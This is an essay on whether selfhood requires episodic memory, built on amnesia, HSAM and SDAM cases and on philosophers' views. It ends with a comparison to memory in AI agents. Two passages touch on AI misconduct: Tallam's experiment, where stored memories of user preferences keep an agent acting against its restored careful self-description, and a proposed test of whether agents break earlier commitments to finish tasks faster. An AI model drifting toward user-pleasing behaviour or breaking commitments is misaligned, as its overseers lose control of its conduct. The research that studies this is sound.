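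K.C. provides the best evidence against this answer. He learned about his new personality when he could not recall any events, so at least part of a self-concept can form without episodic memory. However, he already had an idea of himself as someone with a character, which a child still has to acquire. Whether a child could acquire it without any episodic memory is unknown and may remain so, because even people with developmental amnesia may have a little.

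### A thinner past as a loss

Even someone who denies that selfhood requires remembering may think that a person who can't relive the past is missing something valuable. D.B. often broke down in tears over what he could not recall. He said of the missing information, "I don't know, but I should, shouldn't I?"

The evidence gives no reason to deny that being unable to relive one's past is a loss. But the objection is about what makes a life go well, and a person can lack something valuable and still have a self. D.B.'s distress suggests that he had one, since he was upset about what had happened to *him*. He had lost an ability he once had, whereas McKinnon, as far as anyone knows, never had it, and she describes her life as very satisfying. Her satisfaction doesn't prove that she is missing nothing, because she doesn't know what reliving is like.

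Well-being doesn't always decline with memory either. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett report that among people with memory impairments, a weaker sense of self goes with lower well-being. Yet people with advanced dementia report greater well-being than people with only mild memory impairment. One hypothesis is that as memory constrains people less, they can view their own past more favorably. If so, some of them may be happier because they see themselves less accurately.

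### Klein on trait knowledge

If reliving the past doesn't produce the sense of self-continuity, Klein suggests that it may rest on knowledge of one's own traits, which is remarkably hard to destroy. Klein and his colleagues examined people with amnesia, autism, Alzheimer's disease and other disorders, and had yet to find anyone who could not describe their own traits reliably and accurately. D.B. could not name any childhood friends and said that the British had discovered America in 1812, but he still knew his own character. That knowledge is one of the few things that could have supported his belief that he had lived a long life.

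This is a reasonable guess, but the resilience of trait knowledge makes it difficult to test. To show that the sense of continuity depends on trait knowledge, researchers would need to find someone who had lost that knowledge and see whether the sense of continuity went too. "Accurately" also needs qualifying, because people with dementia sometimes describe their character as it was before they became ill.

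The idea has another weakness. A woman can know that she is stubborn without knowing that she was stubborn in 1972, or that she existed then. She needs something else to connect the trait with her past.

Klein offers trait knowledge only as a possibility. Later in the same paper he favours the view he also defended in 2014, that the feeling of sameness comes with being conscious and needs no evidence. On this view, people look for evidence in memory only when they or someone else asks whether they are still the same person. *The Seven Selves of Dementia* reports a finding that fits this view. When people with mild Alzheimer's disease worry about threats to their continuity, they draw on autobiographical memory more than healthy people do.

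Klein's most striking example is Zasetsky, a Russian soldier who suffered massive brain damage in the Second World War. He lost most of his memory for both events and facts about his life, and said he had no clear idea of his preferences, beliefs, values or goals. Yet he was painfully aware of himself as someone who had lost these things and wanted to recover them. Nobody tested whether he still knew his own personality traits, and Klein assumes he kept some of this knowledge. If he had lost it all, his case would count against the idea that the sense of continuity depends on it.

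Memory does seem to affect how old a person feels. J.G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, could not recall anything after 1948. Nearly thirty years later he still believed he was a young man, and his face in the mirror stunned him. Rau describes P.H., an 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who looked at photographs of herself from seven decades. She recognised herself seven times out of eight in those from her twenties and thirties, but only two times out of twenty in the others.

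McKinnon has the opposite experience: she feels that she has always been her present age. This may be because she keeps her knowledge of herself up to date and remembers no scenes in which she is younger. Unlike J.G., she is right about her age, but both took it for granted that they had a past.

### Schechtman on the life story

The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks people make themselves into selves by understanding their lives as stories. In the netn.fi interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she explains that people rarely put the whole story into words. They keep track of it in the background, and it affects how they act and what they experience. When she answers an interviewer, for instance, she understands herself as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career.

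A story in her sense has three features. Each event gets its significance from its place in the whole, some events matter more than others, and understanding the story requires taking several points of view at once. In a life, these include the points of view of one's past and future selves.

The story a person tells about their life has to fit basic facts, such as where they were born and who their friends are. Mackenzie and Poltera, in *Reply to Commentaries*, call this the reality constraint. They also describe an articulation constraint, which concerns whether the person can make the story intelligible to others. They think Schechtman interprets both constraints too strictly.

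Rau uses McKinnon as a counterexample to narrative views of the self. He argues that McKinnon has no narrative capacity, so these views imply that she has no self, which he considers plainly false. But Rau relies on a magazine profile, and the same profile suggests that McKinnon can tell a story. In it, she laughs about what went wrong at her wedding and gives reasons for leaving her parents' religion. The stories in Schechtman's account consist largely of facts about a person's history, and McKinnon knows many of these facts about her own.

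McKinnon's case is a more serious problem for Schechtman's view that people are connected in experience to their past and future selves by occupying those selves' points of view. To McKinnon, the bride in her wedding album seems like someone else. But she enjoys novels and films, so she might still understand the bride's hopes and fears as a reader understands a character's. If that kind of understanding is enough to connect her to her past self, the narrative view does not require episodic memory.

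If Schechtman holds that selfhood requires reliving the past, she would have to conclude that McKinnon is less of a self than other people and explain what McKinnon can't do as a result. Schechtman wanted to account for abilities such as taking responsibility for one's actions, and nothing in the accounts of McKinnon's life suggests that she lacks them.

### Strawson on living without one

In *Against Narrativity*, the philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both the psychological thesis that people normally experience their lives as stories and the ethical thesis that they must do so to live well. He uses himself as an example. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up to meet him, but he has no sense that the self he is now was there. He also doesn't experience his life as a story, and he doesn't think this makes it any less good.

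Strawson argues that the past can shape people who never think about it, just as years of practice shape the way musicians play. For example, one of Hirst's amnesic patients, a former executive, could not remember his job but still carried himself like an executive.

Strawson calls people like himself "Episodic". They know that they are human beings with long lives, but they don't think of the self they are now as something that was there in the more distant past or will be there in the more distant future. He calls people who do think of their present self as something that was and will be there "Diachronic". Being Episodic in this sense does not mean having strong episodic memory.

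Strawson insists that being Episodic has nothing to do with poor memory. His example is the novelist John Updike, who had a powerful memory but wrote that he constantly felt he was "just beginning". A person with HSAM could therefore be Episodic in Strawson's sense, and a person with SDAM could be Diachronic. McKinnon does not fit neatly into either category, because the bride feels like a stranger to her, yet she feels she has always been who she is now.

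The claim that Episodic people live well rests heavily on what Strawson and a few writers say about themselves. *Spectator to One's Own Life* makes this objection and predicts that a life without any sense of one's past and future self would be psychologically fragmented and lack integrity. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) argue that truly episodic self-experience in mental illness undermines a person's identity. But mental illness can disrupt a life in many other ways, so these cases don't show what Episodic experience does by itself.

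SDAM might provide a better test. McKinnon has a stable marriage and has kept the values that led her to marry against her father's wishes. If other people with SDAM were Episodic and their friends found them as reliable as anyone else, the prediction of a fragmented life would look doubtful.

Strawson's view also affects how to interpret a weak life story. If a woman with SDAM had one, researchers could not conclude that her poor memory had damaged her self, because some people with ordinary memories may have no life story at all.

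### Why no case study can settle numerical identity

Even a complete account of McKinnon's memory wouldn't settle whether she is the same person as the bride in the album, because the answer also depends on what makes someone the same person over time. A philosopher who thinks that people are living organisms would say that she is, because the same organism has been alive throughout. Another philosopher could accept the same findings but think that identity consists in remembering one's past experiences, and might then have to say that she isn't.

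Klein accepts that his findings about what gives people a sense of continuity do not establish that people are right to have it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid invented a case to cast doubt on the theory that a person is whoever he remembers being. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. According to the theory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general can't remember being the boy, so the theory also implies that he is not the boy.

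Grice's chain of overlapping memories solves Reid's problem by linking the general to the boy through the officer. It doesn't help with a person who can't relive anything, because that person has no relived experiences to form the chain. A philosopher who counted only relived experiences would have to say that such a person does not persist from one year to the next. Most people would sooner reject the theory, but that is a judgement about which conclusion is more believable. A philosopher could instead accept that the person does not persist, or allow other kinds of memory to count.

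Joseph Butler, another eighteenth-century critic of Locke, argued that memory can't be what makes someone the same person over time, because remembering already presupposes it. If we say that a woman truly remembers her wedding, and doesn't just seem to, we already assume that she was the bride. Vanbeveren-Lee (2025), in *Identity-Less Personal Past*, describes how later philosophers tried to avoid this circularity with "quasi-memory", which resembles memory but whose definition doesn't require the person who remembers an experience to be the one who had it.

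Klein thinks that R.B.'s case also weakens Butler's objection, because it shows that a person can recollect an event without feeling that the memory is his own. But Butler's point was about whose experience a memory must be, and R.B. could have been the person in his memories even though they did not feel like his.

Schechtman now separates numerical identity from the abilities that memory supports. She calls someone who can understand her life as continuing over time and take responsibility for it a "moral self", and thinks people can have this selfhood to different degrees. Being a "basic person" requires none of these abilities, so babies and people with severe dementia are basic persons. Since Schechtman bases numerical identity on being a basic person, she can hold that someone who loses all memory still exists, even if that person has lost much of their moral selfhood. Her view is an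 alternative to the memory theory, but both depend on argument rather than on tests of patients.

### What HSAM adds

HSAM provides evidence about a different claim, that remembering more of one's life makes the self stronger, truer or more coherent.

A stronger self might mean a firmer sense of self-continuity, but nobody has measured this in people with HSAM. Strawson's memory of falling out of the boat is a reason not to assume that they have one. He remembers the fall from the inside but has no sense that his present self was there, and thousands of other vivid memories might not give him that sense either. Most people also have no doubt that they lived their own childhood, so HSAM could add little to their certainty.

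HSAM also does not show whether episodic memory alone is enough for a sense of continuity, because people with HSAM know many facts about themselves too. To test this, researchers would need someone who had episodic memory but no factual memory. Klein knows of no such person and doubts that one could exist.

Better recall might give people a truer picture of themselves, although people with HSAM are still open to false memories. Strawson thinks that some people distort their past simply because they want a coherent story and have forgotten too much to tell one accurately. People with HSAM should make this mistake less often.

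In the 2017 experiment, people with highly superior autobiographical memory recalled the experimenter's stories about as well as other people did, which suggests that their memory favours their own part in events. Someone who wants to know whether she is considerate needs to know how she affects others. If she remembers everything she said in a quarrel but little of what her sister said, remembering more could make her more certain of a one-sided view.

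People can also be right about someone's character without remembering exact details. Strawson mentions John Dean, who testified about his conversations with President Nixon during the Watergate hearings. Recordings later showed that Dean misremembered what people said in particular conversations but was right about their basic positions. Likewise, knowing that one usually avoids arguments may matter more to a self-concept than remembering the date and wording of each argument.

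A coherent life story need not be true. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe HW, a man with brain damage who had been married for 30 years but thought he had been married for only four months. He correctly said that he had four children. When an interviewer asked how he could have had them in so short a time, he said they were adopted, which was false but made his story more consistent.

Having many memories and a talent for storytelling is not enough for coherence either. Rau discusses Mr Thompson, another of Sacks's patients, who could not form lasting new memories but still had many from before his illness. He talked constantly, using pieces of his old life to invent explanations of what was happening around him. The stories never formed a coherent whole, and Sacks rarely felt that there was still a person behind them.

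People with HSAM don't have this problem, since they know where and when they are. But they may find it harder to form a life story, because that requires treating some events as more important than others, and they have far more events to choose from. Jill Price found selecting events this way strange when she wrote her memoir, while Bob Petrella enjoyed it when he compiled his "Book of Bob". Both had an enormous number of memories, so their different reactions probably had more to do with temperament than with how much they could recall.

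## What the cases suggest about AI agents with memory

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Its developers decide what record of the past it has. They can give it a dated log of everything it has done or a single page of facts, and they can swap one for the other in a minute. No one can give Susie McKinnon Jill Price's memory, so agents seem to offer a way to test how records of events contribute to a steady character and good choices. Whether the results apply to people depends on how similar an agent's memory is to a person's.

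### How an agent remembers

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that give it language, general knowledge and habits of response. In ordinary use, the weights do not change between sessions. The model also works from its context window, a limited space that holds the text of the current session, such as instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. The model keeps none of this text when the session ends. Agent memory consists of records that the software stores outside the weights and can bring back in later sessions.

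Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, describe a cycle of three steps. In formation, the system picks out material from a session that may be useful later. In evolution, it merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and discards entries of little use. In retrieval, it searches the store for material relevant to the current task and adds what it finds to the context window. The survey writes the agent's next action as

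a = π(o, m, Q)

Here o is what the agent observes now, m is what the search returned, Q is the task, and π is the model's way of turning these into an action. Earlier sessions affect the action only through m and any traces they left in the outside world, such as edited files. If the search misses a record, that record doesn't affect the action, however important it is.

*MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search. The system stores every message with its date and sender, splits it into sentences and converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts a question in the same way and looks for the closest matches. A line from a conversation often makes little sense alone, so the system also fetches the message before each match and the two after it. It then ranks these clusters and passes the best ones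 to the model in date order.

Commercial products usually keep less. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of the coding assistant Claude Code starts with a fresh context window, into which the software loads the user's written instructions and up to 200 lines of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. The model can open longer notes when needed. If the user has the software condense a long conversation, it reloads the main instruction file afterwards, but instructions given only in conversation can be lost. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses past chats, saved memories and a running summary, but it does not retain every detail or search the user's history for every reply.

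Both companies also reorganise old records in the background. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature, still in research preview, that reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced, leaving the old store unchanged. OpenAI calls its background process "dreaming". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figures for factual recall, which rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, still leaving about one fact in six wrong or missing.

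### One coding assistant with two kinds of record

Suppose a coding assistant maintains an online shop. On 3 March it installs version 5 of a payment library, and the shop charges some customers twice. The assistant and a developer, Ana, try three repairs, give up and go back to version 4. Ana tells the assistant never to change the payment code without her approval.

In October the company runs the same model as two assistants. One can search complete, dated logs of every session. The other starts each session with a short file of facts and commitments. The file includes the double charges and Ana's rule but doesn't describe the day itself.

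| Request in October | Assistant with full logs | Assistant with the short file |
|---|---|---|
| "What did we do on 3 March?" | Can give the day's work in order | Has no record of the date |
| "Update all the libraries" | Asks Ana first if the search finds her instruction | Has her rule in front of it from the start |
| "Why does Ana have to approve this?" | Can quote what she said | Can mention the double charges |
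| "Version 6 is out. Is it safe?" | Can check whether it fixes what went wrong in March | Has to run new tests or ask |

Like a person with HSAM, the first assistant can start from a date and give the events of that day. The second resembles a person with SDAM, and has Ana's rule roughly as McKinnon knows about the attack on her husband. The second assistant may be safer when someone asks it to update everything, because Ana's rule doesn't depend on a successful search. But it is worse off when a detail that nobody thought worth writing down turns out to matter, which is also the likely drawback of SDAM.

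### Where the likeness fails

When the software retrieves the log of 3 March, the model receives text, as it would from a manual or an email. There is no evidence that this involves re-experiencing. In this respect both assistants are more like McKinnon than Price, and the one with full logs is like McKinnon with a perfect diary. That assistant also makes different mistakes from people with HSAM, who can absorb a false detail into a memory and feel certain of it. Its stored messages keep their exact wording, but the search can miss them and the model can misread them.

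*REMem* (2026), from researchers at Ohio State University and Intuit, describes language agents' memory as still mainly semantic, and current agents as poor at recollecting past interactions and reasoning about them. Its method links facts and short summaries of events to times, and improved scores by 3.4 percentage points on tests of recollection and 13.4 on tests of reasoning. The paper treats episodic memory as remembering when and where things happened, so an agent could excel at it without providing evidence about whether it relives past events.

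The weights are another difference. Both coding assistants write in the same style and are equally cautious about deleting files because they run on the same model. No log of their sessions records where these habits came from. Training can even influence how a model defines "I". *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trains models on five such definitions, including the weights, a single running copy and the whole family of related models. A model trained this way could describe itself even if its memory store were empty.

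People also have temperaments and skills that they can't trace to particular days. But a child's experiences shape her character and leave her with memories over the same years, whereas an agent's character is largely in place before its first log begins. An agent with no logs is therefore comparable at most to an adult who has lost her event memories. The best remaining defence of the episodic necessity claim is that a person needs event memories to form a self in the first place, and agents provide no evidence for or against that.

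Several copies of an agent can also share one past. Programmers often keep several working copies of the same code, and Anthropic states that Claude uses a single directory of notes for all the working copies on one machine. If one copy of the agent promises Ana a report by Friday and writes this down, another can read the note an hour later and may have to keep a promise it did not make. No one with HSAM or SDAM has been in this position. Grice's chain of overlapping memories would connect every copy of the agent to the same earlier session.

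Sharing memory has practical benefits. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reported that document checking became 30 percent faster when agents could draw on problems noticed in earlier sessions. This looks more like an office using well-kept files than like one person remembering.

### Proposals that borrow from human cases

Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, starts from Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G., who could not keep new memories for more than a few minutes. He still responded to music, took part in religious services and carried out complex tasks he had learned. Menon concludes that human identity has several "anchors" (events, skills, emotions, bodily habits and relationships) and that the others can partly compensate when one fails. An agent that keeps everything in one store has no other anchors to compensate if that store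 fails.

As a remedy, Menon proposes spreading an agent's identity over six files. They would contain its character and values, a log of events, procedures that have worked, notes on what matters most, relationships, and markers for checking whether its behaviour has drifted. Menon derives that if a file contributing a share w of the agent's identity is lost, at least 1 − w of that identity should remain, minus any damage the loss does to the other files.

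This is an untested design proposal. Only the first two files exist in the released software, and Menon did not remove any file to measure the effect. The formula assumes that the files contribute in largely separate ways, which Menon acknowledges is untested. He also notes that Jimmie went on having experiences between his lapses, whereas an agent starts afresh each time the software calls it. By "identity" he means consistent behaviour, values and knowledge.

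Another problem with the comparison is that Jimmie's skills did not depend on the system that had failed, whereas all six files are text that the same software has to load and the same model has to read. One loading error could make them all unavailable. Agents' weights also seem to be an equivalent of skills that survive without recall, although Menon writes that present agents have none. An agent that lost every file could still write code and hold a polite conversation, but nothing would distinguish it from other copies of the model.

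Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, asks what makes a user feel that a robot companion is still the same one after an update or a move to a new body. Ru proposes that users compare the robot with a mental picture of how it looks, sounds and moves, how it usually behaves, and what they have shared with it. Some features matter more than others in this comparison, so a new shell may matter little, while the loss of a joke that only the user and the robot understood may matter a great deal. Whether the user believes the robot was repaired or replaced by a copy should also make a difference.

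Ru presents these ideas as predictions, and the evidence behind them comes from related research. De Freitas and colleagues (2026) examined 54,861 online posts and surveyed 1,452 people about the removal of intimate conversation from the companion app Replika and the launch of GPT-5. After the updates, posts were more negative and more often expressed loss or a wish to have the old version back. This shows that some users felt a loss, but not that missing memories caused it. In an earlier experiment by Aylett and colleagues (2013), when an agent moved to another body, its memory of past interaction affected how competent people thought it was but did not give them a strong sense that it was the same agent.

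Research on dementia fits this. Ru cites Lewis and Riley (2021), who found that spouses felt less continuity in their relationship when their partner had become hard to talk to, behaved in challenging ways or depended on them for daily tasks. Overall cognitive decline was not significantly linked to this sense of continuity. However, these are the spouses' judgements, so they are comparable to Eric Green's view of whether his wife has changed, not to her own feeling about the bride in the album.

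### Choosing in character with and without memories

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing in agent research to a test of whether a character needs remembered events. The researchers created 11 fictional people with different personalities and had a language model write 1,000 memories for each, covering ages 6 to 50. They then put these characters in 64 situations, such as a neighbourhood dispute, and asked 16 models to pick what a given character would do from four options. The three wrong options were what other characters would do in the same situation.

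The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered all 673 questions with different kinds of information about the character:

| Information about the character | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Occupation only | 25.9% |
| Occupation and 30 retrieved memories | 64.9% |
| Personality profile without memories | 73.0% |
| Personality profile and 30 retrieved memories | 77.7% |

In a test by Peng and colleagues, where guessing would score 25 percent, a profile of a character's traits and values helped a model more than 30 relevant episodes did. Adding the episodes to the profile raised the score by less than five points. But the result partly reflects how the test was made. The memories were written to fit the profile, and experts consulted it when deciding on the right answers, so a model with the profile had the same guide as the examiners. Real people have no such profile, and most of what others know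 about their character comes from watching what they do.

In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues varied only the memories, using 176 of the questions and all 16 models. Accuracy averaged 42.6 percent when the models received the character's own memories chosen to suit the situation, 36.7 percent with a random selection of that character's memories, and 23.5 percent with another character's memories of similar situations. Relevant memories can therefore reduce accuracy if they belong to someone else, which matters for agents that share a memory store. Four psychology students who saw the same memories as the models scored 80.8 percent on a subset of 150 questions, compared with 64.0 percent for the best model. The models apparently had less trouble finding the right episodes than working out what kind of person would have had those experiences.

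In *MemoryForge*, Tang and Guo (2026) separated general memories from detailed ones. Their system invents a life for a fictional person at three levels: summaries of whole periods, descriptions of routine activities, and single events with dialogue and thoughts. They removed each level in turn, asked 50 characters a total of 2,500 questions, and had language models grade the answers. Removing the single events did the most harm to the agent's ability to act and speak like the character and to justify its choices. The summaries of life periods were especially important for keeping the character consistent.

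The split resembles one in amnesia, where people kept a steady view of themselves but had trouble giving examples of their traits. The similarity may arise partly because Tang and Guo modelled the three levels on a theory of human autobiographical memory. With GPT-5.4-Mini, the full set of memories raised the overall score from 4.14 to 4.61 out of 5 compared with a short description of the character, but lowered the score for staying civil under provocation from 4.97 to 4.52. With a detailed past, a truck driver character answered rudeness more like a truck driver and less like a cautious assistant.

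*AI YOU Town* (2026) reports a smaller comparison in which eight characters each spoke for 100 turns, either with a fixed description and the full history of the conversation or with a reminder of who they were at regular intervals. A language model rated how well they stayed in character at 3.88 out of 5 with the full history and 4.72 with the reminders. The paper also tested how well agents answered questions about earlier conversations after losing some or all of their memory. Removing all memory lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.628 to 0.417. Removing only the summaries of events lowered another model's score from 0.641 to 0.618, and removing only the general facts lowered it to 0.631. Agents need some record to answer questions about the past, but either kind can largely make up for the loss of the other.

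### An agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026 a personal assistant named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also denied that it could send the user messages on the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the surrounding software, which supplied Paul's character in the standing instructions at the start of a session but left it out of every later turn. The agent still had the whole conversation, including everything it had written as Paul.

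This let Fraile Navarro vary the instructions that said the agent was Paul without changing its history. In each test session, the agent made between one and 15 automatic checks for things to do before it received a message from a person. None of 20 sessions went wrong when the instructions were present on every turn, but 37 of 40 did when they were present only on the first. In those failures, the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the message was for it, or sent the user a code meant for the automatic checks. When the instructions were put back, the agent acted as Paul again in all ten sessions of the main follow-up test.

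The history made some difference. The agent never treated Paul as someone else in the 20 sessions where, just before the instructions disappeared, it had a rich conversation as Paul with a person instead of an automatic check. The conversation may have helped because a person took part or because it contained more about Paul, and the experiment can't separate the two.

An agent could also sound normal after losing its persona. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the user's protest brought back ordinary conversation. In a later test, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered this way who the user was talking to. Of the 18 recovered agents, one answered as Paul and most of the rest said they were Claude. All 17 agents that had kept their instructions answered as Paul. These counts use categories that he revised after the people and models scoring the answers disagreed, but the original categories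 gave similar results, with 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 answering as Paul.

Paul resembles R.B. only superficially. R.B. never doubted that he was the man in his memories, and lacked only the feeling that the memories were his. The agent's replies are evidence about which name and role the model took up, and Fraile Navarro does not treat them as evidence of experience. The study is more useful as a check on Menon's proposal. Paul's character files and the log were still on the computer, but neither was enough to maintain the Paul identity once the software stopped loading the character files. The tests covered only one older model and one set of software.

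Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, did the reverse, restoring an agent's self-description but leaving its memory changed. The original description called the agent careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original. Another model scored the agent's answers on five risky tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a contract.

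| Condition | Strength of the decisive style | Fit with its current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The decisive style had risen by 5 points and was still 3.4 points above its starting level after the original self-description was restored, so 68 percent of the change remained. Someone who read only that description would have expected the agent to be careful. But the test used five tasks, one small model and another model as the judge, so the exact figure means little. The agent may also have been doing what its users seemed to want, since its memories recorded their preferences, and that alone would not show that its character had changed.

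### Lessons that hold and lessons that are only analogies

An agent can act consistently without records of particular events, as long as it has a good description of its character and the software keeps that description in the context window. The *HEART-Bench* profiles, the reminders in *AI YOU Town* and the sessions in which Paul kept his identity all support this. It agrees with the cases of K.C. and the other patients who knew their own traits without remembering events, but the reasons may be quite different. K.C. somehow learned what he had become, whereas a developer wrote the agent's description. Tallam's experiment adds the condition that the rest of the memory store must not lead the agent to act against that description.

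Keeping more records does not necessarily improve an agent's judgement. Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026), in *Synthius-Mem*, tested a system that reduces conversations to organised facts about a person. It correctly answered 94.4 percent of 1,813 questions about long conversations, while a model given the complete conversations answered 85.5 percent. The advantage probably comes from the shorter input, since models can miss details in the middle of a very long text. However, Gadzhiev and Kislov work for the company that makes the system, and the questions test recall more than judgement. Saving everything and retrieving selectively can also work well. *MemMachine* keeps the original messages and scored 91.7 percent on the same benchmark with its trick questions excluded. On another test of long-term memory, adjusting how much it retrieved raised its score by 4.2 percentage points.

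This lesson is also consistent with the little that is known about HSAM, since people who can recall what happened on nearly every day predicted their own feelings no better than others did. But a model that misses a line in a long transcript makes a different kind of mistake from a woman who misjudges how an election will affect her, so neither result is evidence for the other.

The remaining comparisons are only analogies. An agent without logs has not lost a feeling it used to have. Jimmie G.'s case gives developers a reason to try several anchors, but it isn't evidence that the anchors will work. An agent's answer that it is Paul can help a developer find a fault. But that answer is much weaker evidence of a sense of self-continuity than D.B.'s remark that he had lived a long life, because a developer can reverse the answer by changing a few lines of instructions.

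### An experiment with exchangeable pasts

None of these experiments examined whether an agent keeps a commitment from an earlier session, although that is one of the main things people want from a lasting character. The coding assistant would be a good subject. Researchers could have one model work on 40 software projects for ten sessions each, log everything, and make sure that it accepts several commitments along the way, such as asking before it deletes customer data. They would then continue every project from the same point under five conditions:

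- no records
- full, dated logs
- a short file of facts and commitments
- both the logs and the file
- logs of equal length from a different project

Everything else, including the instructions about the agent's name and role, would stay the same. Someone who had not seen the later tasks should write the short file from the logs. Otherwise the file might contain the answers, much as the profiles in *HEART-Bench* did. The last condition would show whether any effect of the logs came from their content or just from the amount of text.

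Each version of the agent would first predict how it would act in various situations and then face them without warning, to test whether its conduct matched its self-description. Next it would get a task that it could finish faster by breaking a commitment. Finally, it would face a problem that resembled an old one but needed a different solution because something had changed. Scorers would not know which version produced the results. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that the same question with the same memory can produce different outputs, so every test would need many runs.

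If consistent conduct requires event records, the agent with only the short file should break more commitments than the agent with both kinds of record. If more records improve judgement, the agent with both should also do best on the changed problem, though it might instead repeat the old solution because the logs describe it so fully. The agent with no records would show how much of the conduct comes from the weights. Researchers could also add two copies that share one store and test whether the second keeps a promise that only the first made.
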